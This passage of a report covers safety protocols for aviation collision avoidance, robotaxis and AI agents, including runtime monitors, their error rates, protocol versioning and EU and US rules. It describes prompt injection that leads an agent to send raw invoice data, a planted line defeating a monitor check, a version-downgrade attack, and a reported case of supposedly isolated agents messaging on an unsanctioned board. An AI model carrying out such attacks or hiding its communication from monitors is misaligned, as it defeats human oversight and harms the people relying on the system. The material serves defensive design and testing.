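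Only about 30 per cent of pilots had trained for advisories that take one aircraft through the other's height, and EUROCONTROL recorded none who had trained for a reversal. Version 7.1 of TCAS relies on reversals when one crew disobeys. The pilots who obeyed must then do the opposite of what they were just told, possibly for the first time in their careers.

Pilots who respond too weakly need a different kind of help, since they may not know they did anything wrong. An aircraft's flight recorder shows when the pilot moved the controls and how fast the aircraft responded, so an airline can go through the record with the crew. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add measures based on the second radar method to its shared flight-data dashboard in 2025. That method is better for this purpose because, under the first, an airline might reprimand a pilot for flying the wrong way when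 he had levelled off a second and a half after the deadline.

### Teaching people to supervise AI systems

Training for people who supervise AI agents should also start from why they fail. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, described earlier, few people refused a dangerous command, and refusals became rarer as a session went on. Many testers may not have recognised the danger, and a lesson on dangerous commands could help. It would help less with the later decline, because that happens when people stop reading the prompts; they don't forget within an hour what a dangerous command looks like. The remedy is probably to show fewer prompts.

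A fair trial of such a lesson would need a comparison group that spends the same time with the agent without the lesson. If untrained users refuse 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did overall, each group needs roughly 140 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Researchers should also count refusals of harmless commands, since training can make people suspicious of everything.

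Training should be judged mainly by how well the person and the software do together. Anthropic's testers caught very little that its classifier had missed. Teaching people to spot commands the classifier already blocks would greatly improve their scores but make almost no difference to safety, so a course should concentrate on the kinds of command that get past the classifier. The tester should repeat the measurement after several months without a refresher, because training for rare events is of little use if its effect lasts only a week.

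People also learn by working with a system, but they may learn habits that suit only one version of it. A dispatcher who has practised with the courier's agent for a month may notice that it always checks with her before cancelling a job, and stop looking for cancellations herself. If an update removes the check, her habit makes her more likely to miss a cancellation. The Hanabi agents developed similar private conventions with their training partners. Practice sessions should therefore include occasions when the agent is wrong, silent or slower than usual, and people should practise again after any update that changes its behaviour.

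### Standard phrases and reading back

When a controller gives an instruction during a TCAS resolution advisory (RA), IFATCA tells pilots to reply, "Unable, TCAS RA." The controller then knows that the crew will not comply, and why. The controller should answer "Roger" and stop giving instructions. Because the wording is fixed, neither the pilot nor the controller has to compose or interpret a sentence while an alarm is sounding.

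Pilots also read instructions back to the controller so that he can correct any mistakes. This catches misheard words, but not information that was wrong to begin with. At Überlingen, an accurate read-back of the Boeing's position would have repeated the controller's mistake, and he would probably have confirmed it.

With AI systems, the read-back should state the action that will follow. If the customer's agent writes "hold off on Thursday" and the courier's agent replies "holding off on Thursday", the reply repeats the ambiguity. "I will cancel the delivery and refund the payment" lets the customer object if that isn't what they meant. Similarly, a remote assistant who hears a firefighter say "back it up" should reply by saying where the car will stop.

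### Running a joint exercise

Groups that train separately may learn their own part without learning anyone else's. A joint exercise brings them together to look for faults in the protocol. The organiser starts by choosing one gap, and the five kinds identified at Überlingen are a good list to choose from. One example is the priority gap in California's robotaxi rules, where a police officer and a dispatcher can give the same car conflicting orders.

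The participants should know that an exercise will take place some time that month, but not when it will happen or what will go wrong. The organiser mixes the conflict with routine calls so that they can't guess which one matters. A dummy plays the injured person, and a safety driver sits in the car with a brake. The record of one run might look like this invented example:

| Time | Event | Who knows about it |
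|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The officer tells the remote assistant to keep the car still because somebody is lying behind it | Officer, assistant |
| 1:00 | The dispatcher orders all robotaxis out of the area | Dispatcher, fleet software |
| 1:20 | The fleet software directs the car to leave | Fleet software, car |
| 1:25 | The car starts to reverse and the safety driver brakes | Officer, safety driver |
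| 1:50 | The officer gets through to the assistant again | Officer, assistant |

The last column is the most useful part of the record. Nobody in this run broke a rule. The assistant had information about only the first order, and the fleet software about only the second. The organiser can get the times from logs and recordings, but has to interview the participants separately, before they compare notes, to learn what each expected the others to do.

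The company then revises the protocol. It might decide that an order from an officer at the scene overrides any general order until he releases the car, and that the dispatcher gets a message explaining why one car is staying. The next run should test that revision with different people and a changed situation. For example, the officer might leave in an ambulance without releasing the car, which would then block the street indefinitely. The new rule would have prevented the accident, but it introduces a liveness failure, so it also needs a time limit or somebody else who can release the car.

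A few successful exercises can't show that failures are rare, just as a few clean software trials can't. But one failure is enough to justify fixing the rules if the record shows that competent people acted reasonably and the rules caused the failure.

### Training or redesign

An organisation can respond to a failure by retraining people or changing the system, and both have happened with TCAS. Version 7.1 replaced the alert "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which had accounted for up to two thirds of advisories, with "level off, level off". EUROCONTROL notes that the old wording didn't make clear which manoeuvre pilots should make. Changing it helped everyone who flew with the new version, though instructors could have kept explaining the old alert to every new pilot instead.

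Pilots followed 63 per cent of "level off" advisories and 31 per cent of those to climb or descend, as measured by the second radar method. This doesn't prove that the new wording worked, because levelling off is a routine manoeuvre and the study has no figures from before the change.

A more ambitious redesign lets the autopilot fly the advisory. On Airbus aircraft with this function, the manoeuvre starts without delay, and the crew watch it and can take over. Airbus, which sells the function, presents it in *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* as a way to improve compliance. With the autopilot off, the function can only guide the pilot, who has to fly the manoeuvre by hand. In the survey, only 59 per cent of pilots who described an unfollowed advisory had been flying on automatic control at the time. Even with the autopilot on, a pilot who trusts his eyes more than TCAS can disconnect the autopilot.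 Michalski and Drozdowski don't report separately on aircraft that have the function, so their figures can't show how much it helps.

Airbus has also developed a function that, after a traffic advisory, slows an aircraft approaching its assigned height so that TCAS no longer predicts a collision with traffic at the next level. This could prevent a large share of advisories, since 65 per cent of those in the radar study were instructions to level off. Pilots would then have even less experience of real advisories and would need more simulator practice for the ones that remained.

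Critics object that training is often an excuse for not fixing a poor interface. Sending a crew on a course is cheap, and it puts the blame on them. The objection is strongest when experienced, trained people keep making the same mistake. If half of a company's remote assistants press the wrong button during a power cut, the company should move the button. People also forget their training, and staff who join after a course miss it.

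But redesign takes time. The improved reversals in version 7.1 came six years after Überlingen, whereas an airline could start unannounced simulator sessions next month. Some errors also come from reasonable but mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that a pilot who can see the other aircraft is safer relying on his eyes, and rewording won't remove those errors. A redesign needs training too, because crews who don't expect the autopilot to start a climb may fight it.

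The choice also depends on whom the organisation can train. A robotaxi company can train all its remote assistants and test them every few months. It can train some of a city's firefighters, but not the neighbouring town's volunteers who help at a large fire, or the passer-by who finds a car blocking an ambulance. What these untrained people need to do has to be obvious from the car itself.

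## Monitoring, revision and legal duties

Even a well-designed exercise covers only the situations its organiser thought of, and it ends before the system goes into use. A runtime monitor is a program that continues the checking during use. It reads each message or action as it happens, tracks which stage of the protocol the exchange has reached, and allows the message or action, blocks it or reports it.

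### A payment that needs approval

Suppose the shopping agent may pay only what the customer has approved. Every payment has to pass through the monitor, which sits between the agent and the payment service. For each approval, the monitor stores the payee, the amount, the expiry time and whether the agent has used it.

| Step | What the monitor has on record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay the courier £40 | No approval | Block, and ask the customer |
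| The customer approves £40 to the courier, until 6 p.m. | No approval | Store the approval |
| The agent tries to pay £45 because the price has risen | £40 approved, unused | Block, and ask again |
| The courier drops the price, and the agent pays £40 at 5 p.m. | £40 approved, unused | Allow, and mark the approval as used |
| The agent gets no receipt and tries to pay £40 again | £40 approved, used | Block and report |

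The last block stops the customer from paying twice, but the agent still needs a way to look up whether the first payment went through. The monitor must also check an approval and mark it as used in a single operation. Otherwise two payments sent at the same moment could both get through, like the cancellation and delivery that collided in the courier's software.

The approval has to reach the monitor from the customer's own device, because the rule can't protect her if the agent can report that she agreed. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) keeps approval separate from the agent in a system where a language model responds to computer incidents. Ordinary functions validate the approval, and the model can't supply the facts the monitor relies on. The paper's four runs with a small model illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it would work.

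Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write a similar rule for deletions and other destructive actions:

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The square again means "always", and the diamond means "at some earlier point", so every destructive action needs an earlier approval. In one recorded run, an agent searches a database, reads a record, gets confirmation and deletes the record. The monitor reduces this to two events, an approval and a deletion, and reports no violation because the approval came first. In this general form, the rule links the two events only by run, so the monitor would also report no violation if the agent got confirmation to delete one record and then deleted another. The payment monitor stores the payee and the amount to catch this kind of mismatch.

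Blocking can enforce only safety properties. The monitor can stop a payment that has no approval, but it can't make the courier's agent answer a question. For liveness properties, it can only report that a deadline has passed. The designer must also decide what happens if the monitor crashes. Payments should probably stop until it recovers, but an order to stop the agent should still get through.

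### What the monitor cannot see

The shopping agent might write, "Tell your driver we'll cover the waiting time." The courier could reasonably treat this as a promise, but no payment has taken place and the message has the right format. Kekatos and colleagues leave harmful free text outside the scope of their rules for this reason. A second language model could search the messages for promises, though it would make mistakes. A safer protocol would state that only a fixed type of message creates an obligation, since ordinary code can check those messages.

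A monitor also misses anything the agents communicate outside its channel. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies responsible for technical standards and cybersecurity, addressed this kind of problem in October. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that developers limit communication between agents to intended channels, route any network access through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should also consider placing canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't.

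Some violations are hard to detect because they build up over several permitted steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hostile instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw rows into a file called report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a monitor that examines only this request will allow it.

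Their monitor instead tracks where each file came from. When an agent writes a new file, the monitor links it to everything the agent used to make it, and to the sources of that material, so report.csv remains linked to the raw rows. This is deliberately cautious, because the agent may not have copied every input. A legitimate file of totals is also linked to the raw rows, and the monitor has to account for the fact that adding them up removed the details.

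### Missed violations and false alarms

A monitor can miss a violation or flag a harmless run. Two studies from late 2026 report how often each error occurs.

| Monitor | Violations missed | Alarms on harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kekatos and colleagues, all tasks | 29.9% | 29.3% |
| Kekatos and colleagues, banking | 2.6% | 79.2% |
| Kekatos and colleagues, travel | 83.5% | 11.1% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5.8%, and 5.0% "unknown" | 4.2% |

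Kekatos and colleagues used recordings from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hostile text can divert an agent from its task. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and 1,931 of the 6,680 attacks had succeeded. Five rules required approval before the agent deleted something, disabled a protection, moved money, sent data out or changed a device's settings.

But the recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type, whether or not anyone had wanted it. The researchers acknowledge that a list of keywords would have done equally well. In banking, honest tasks and attacks both involve payments, so the monitor caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged four in five harmless runs. These rates are good evidence that a monitor is no better than the records it reads, but not against monitoring in general. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve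 fields that such records should contain.

The records also have to be trustworthy. Some of the study's rules checked where a payee's details had come from, which made them more discriminating. But a single planted line of text defeated a simple version of this check in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking the details to the lookup that produced them fixed this weakness without adding false alarms.

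Hossain and colleagues got much better figures in a test with complete records. Their monitor caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and returned "unknown" for the other six because part of the history was missing. A cautious system can block those six too. Using the monitor as a gate cut the share of runs in which one agent carried out a forbidden action from 43.3 to 5 per cent. However, the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and had only 36 pairs, so many of the 120 cases must be variations on one another.

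Even a false alarm rate of 4.2 per cent is high when violations are rare. If one action in 1,000 breaks a rule, 100,000 actions include 100 violations, of which this monitor would catch about 89. It would also raise about 4,200 false alarms, so only one alarm in 48 would be real. A company will annoy its customers if it blocks every flagged action, but if it sends them all to a human reviewer, the reviewer will get into the habit of approving them.

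Some false alarms come from treating every change as dangerous. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examines guards that block an action because something has changed since the agent last looked. It uses pairs of scenarios to separate changes that invalidate the action from those that don't. If a courier raises the price after the customer has approved it, the guard should block the payment, but it shouldn't do so just because the driver has changed.

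Some monitor errors are plain programming mistakes. Kekatos and colleagues' software searched tool names for "ack", short for "acknowledge", and found it in "Slack", a chat service, so it counted unrelated tools as approvals. After they corrected this and a similar error, the detection rate rose from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that takes about seven millionths of a second per trace. When one of its layers flagged a run, the agent's answer was wrong 85 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent across all runs. Another layer was right only 24 per cent of the time, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as figures. Testers should therefore test each of a monitor's rules separately.

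A monitor can also help the person who approves or rejects requests. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests. They approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests when shown an ordinary prompt, 32.5 per cent when shown a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2 per cent when shown a short statement of the combined effect, linked to the steps behind it. The difference between the log and the statement could be due to chance. A typical decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt, 39 with the log and 33 with the statement. Volunteers approved 86 per cent of legitimate requests with the statement, compared with 92 per cent with the ordinary prompt.

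Another approach is to prevent the model from choosing a forbidden step. *Concordat* (2026) offers the model only the moves the protocol permits at that point and keeps a monitor as a fallback. A shopping agent built this way wouldn't have "pay" among its options until the customer approved, though it could still pick a permitted option for a bad reason.

### Changing the rules while agents are working

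When a protocol changes, the parties rarely all update on the same day. Version numbers let two agents find out which versions they both support, and they usually use the newest of these.

When two agents fall back to an older protocol version, they can lose a protection without either one breaking a rule. Suppose version 2 of a delivery protocol requires an approval record with every payment and version 1 doesn't. If the shopping agent supports both but the courier's agent supports only version 1, they use version 1 and the payment needs no record. An attacker could pretend to support only version 1 to avoid the requirement. The shopping agent should therefore have a minimum version for payments and refuse to pay under anything older.

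A protocol upgrade also needs a rule for jobs already in progress. A delivery booked on Monday under version 1 may still be open when the courier upgrades to version 2 on Tuesday. Either the delivery finishes under version 1, or both sides explicitly move it to version 2. The monitor has to check each job against the version that applies to it, since using the wrong one might block valid messages or allow forbidden steps.

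The tests to repeat depend on what has changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The protocol | The search for design faults, the conformance tests, and joint runs of old and new versions |
| The language model | Trials with partners and complete jobs |
| An agent's instructions or tools | Jobs that use them, and tests of the agent's permissions |
| The monitor's rules | A replay of stored traces, including those from past incidents |
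| A partner's software | A short round of joint runs |

Testing a monitor on old traces saves compute because no agent has to run. This works badly for a new model, because the traces contain the old model's messages and the new model might have asked a different question partway through a job. The tester therefore has to run the jobs again.

Incidents at other companies are another source of tests. The near-collision in Japan revealed the conflict between TCAS and controllers seventeen months before Überlingen, but the international rules changed only after Überlingen. A useful incident report includes the versions of the protocol, the models and the monitor, and the traces from both sides. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a government workshop in May 2026 recommended common formats for such reports. They also said that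 investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions. The original trace is therefore especially valuable.

The October practices call for developers to share incidents and near-misses with the government voluntarily. They define an incident as an event in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's controls. Actions caused by hostile instructions in a document don't count as uninstructed. The definition also wouldn't cover two agents that follow their instructions but send two vans, or one crew that obeys a controller while another obeys TCAS. A reporting scheme for interaction failures would need a wider definition.

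People harmed by somebody else's agent also need the information. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices include coordinating with affected parties, but they are voluntary, so a victim can't count on being told anything.

### What European law requires as proof

The EU already has detailed law on testing automated systems that interact with one another. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, covers investment firms whose algorithms place orders on trading venues such as stock exchanges. A faulty algorithm can send thousands of orders before anyone notices, and other firms' algorithms will react to them.

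Under Article 6, a firm must test its system against the venue's before it first connects, before it deploys or materially updates an algorithm, and when the venue materially changes its own system. The test must verify that the algorithm interacts as intended with the venue's matching logic, which pairs buyers with sellers, and that it handles the venue's data properly. The regulation's term for this is conformance testing, but it also has much in common with interoperability testing because the firm tests against a real venue's system.

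Article 7 requires the firm to test for unintended behaviour, and for behaviour in stressed markets, in an environment separate from its live trading environment. Article 8 then requires a controlled deployment, which limits the early damage from any mistake that testing missed. The firm sets limits in advance on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses.

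After launch, other articles require the firm to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, and to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. Each year it must test its systems with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. A similar rule for robotaxi companies would have required them to test their remote assistants at twice the load of their busiest day, although the load during the San Francisco power cut may well have been even higher.

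Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. It includes backup or fail-safe plans as possible measures, but doesn't specify a test, a partner to test with or an acceptable failure rate.

| | Trading rules | AI Act, Article 15(4) |
|---|---|---|
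| What the company must show | That its algorithm works with the venue's system as intended | That its system is as resilient as possible |
| Tests the law specifies | Conformance tests with the venue, separate test environments and yearly stress tests | None |
| What happens after a change | New conformance tests before a material update | A new conformity assessment after a substantial modification |
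| Main written proof | Records of who made and approved each material change, and a yearly validation report | Technical documentation, including test logs and signed test reports |

For most of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A provider could submit hundreds of pages of signed reports without ever testing its system with an unfamiliar partner. The trading rules don't guarantee safety either, since an algorithm can pass its test with the venue and still react badly to another firm's algorithm. But under them a supervisor can ask for a specific test and check whether the firm did it. California's robotaxi rules are closer to the AI Act because they rely mostly on certification.

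The AI Act's high-risk duties also don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 15(4) won't apply directly to most of the systems described here, because the Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws, and an agent that books furniture deliveries is probably not high-risk.

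### NIST's work on agents

The United States has begun with voluntary standards. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology on 17 February 2026, set out three aims: to help industry develop standards for agents and help the country lead in international standards bodies, to support open protocols, and to fund or conduct research on agents' security and identity.

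The most concrete result so far concerns identity. In a February concept paper, NIST asked how organisations should identify agents, whether an agent's identity should last or belong to one task, and how to revoke its credentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The concept paper drew more than 600 responses. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* for giving agents a strong identity foundation.

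*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post introduced by Booth (2026), followed on 27 October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. What the agent may do should be separate from what it decides to try, and its actions should be kept in a record it can't alter. The payment monitor works this way, and the courier's agent could use such an identity to check who is cancelling a delivery.

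These principles describe good systems but don't include a way to test for one. NIST accepts that today's standards and technology don't fully meet all of them, and plans demonstrations followed by a practice guide with worked examples. Over the same period, NIST has worked on incidents through the May workshop and the October practices. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its main incident-response guidance and set up a group for exchanging lessons. None of these publications contains a protocol standard with conformance tests, so developers still depend on the MCP and A2A projects' own test suites.

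### Whether to standardise early

NIST argues for acting soon because, without confidence in agents and their ability to work together, developers may face a fragmented market and slow adoption. Xiong and colleagues support early, neutral governance because interoperability depends on lasting arrangements for versions, conformance and changes as well as on message formats, and those arrangements are easier to set up before each company has built its own system. They credit the Agentic AI Foundation with reducing fragmentation by bringing the Agent Communication Protocol into A2A. Fewer protocols also mean fewer bridges between them, and bridges caused many of the failures in Zheng and Zhang's models.

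The objection is that nobody yet knows enough about agents to choose the right rules. Jesse Dunietz, who works on AI standards at NIST, said in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to measure and assure earlier AI systems when agents arrived. For example, a law that made MCP's handshake and sessions compulsory in June 2026 would have prohibited the protocol's improved design a month later. An older example is FIPA's way of defining messages, which many later designers abandoned.

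The AI Act suggests a different danger, that lawmakers set a duty before the standards explaining it are ready. The European Commission cited the late standards as a main reason for proposing the delay.

Waiting can also lock in an immature design. If thousands of companies build on whichever protocol becomes popular first, its mistakes become hard to correct even though no standards body approved them. Regulators can set some rules without choosing a protocol. They could require companies to publish the versions they support, test with their main partners before each material update, limit the first deployment and keep records from both sides. The EU's trading rules already do much of this. They require a test with each venue's system but let venues use different message formats.
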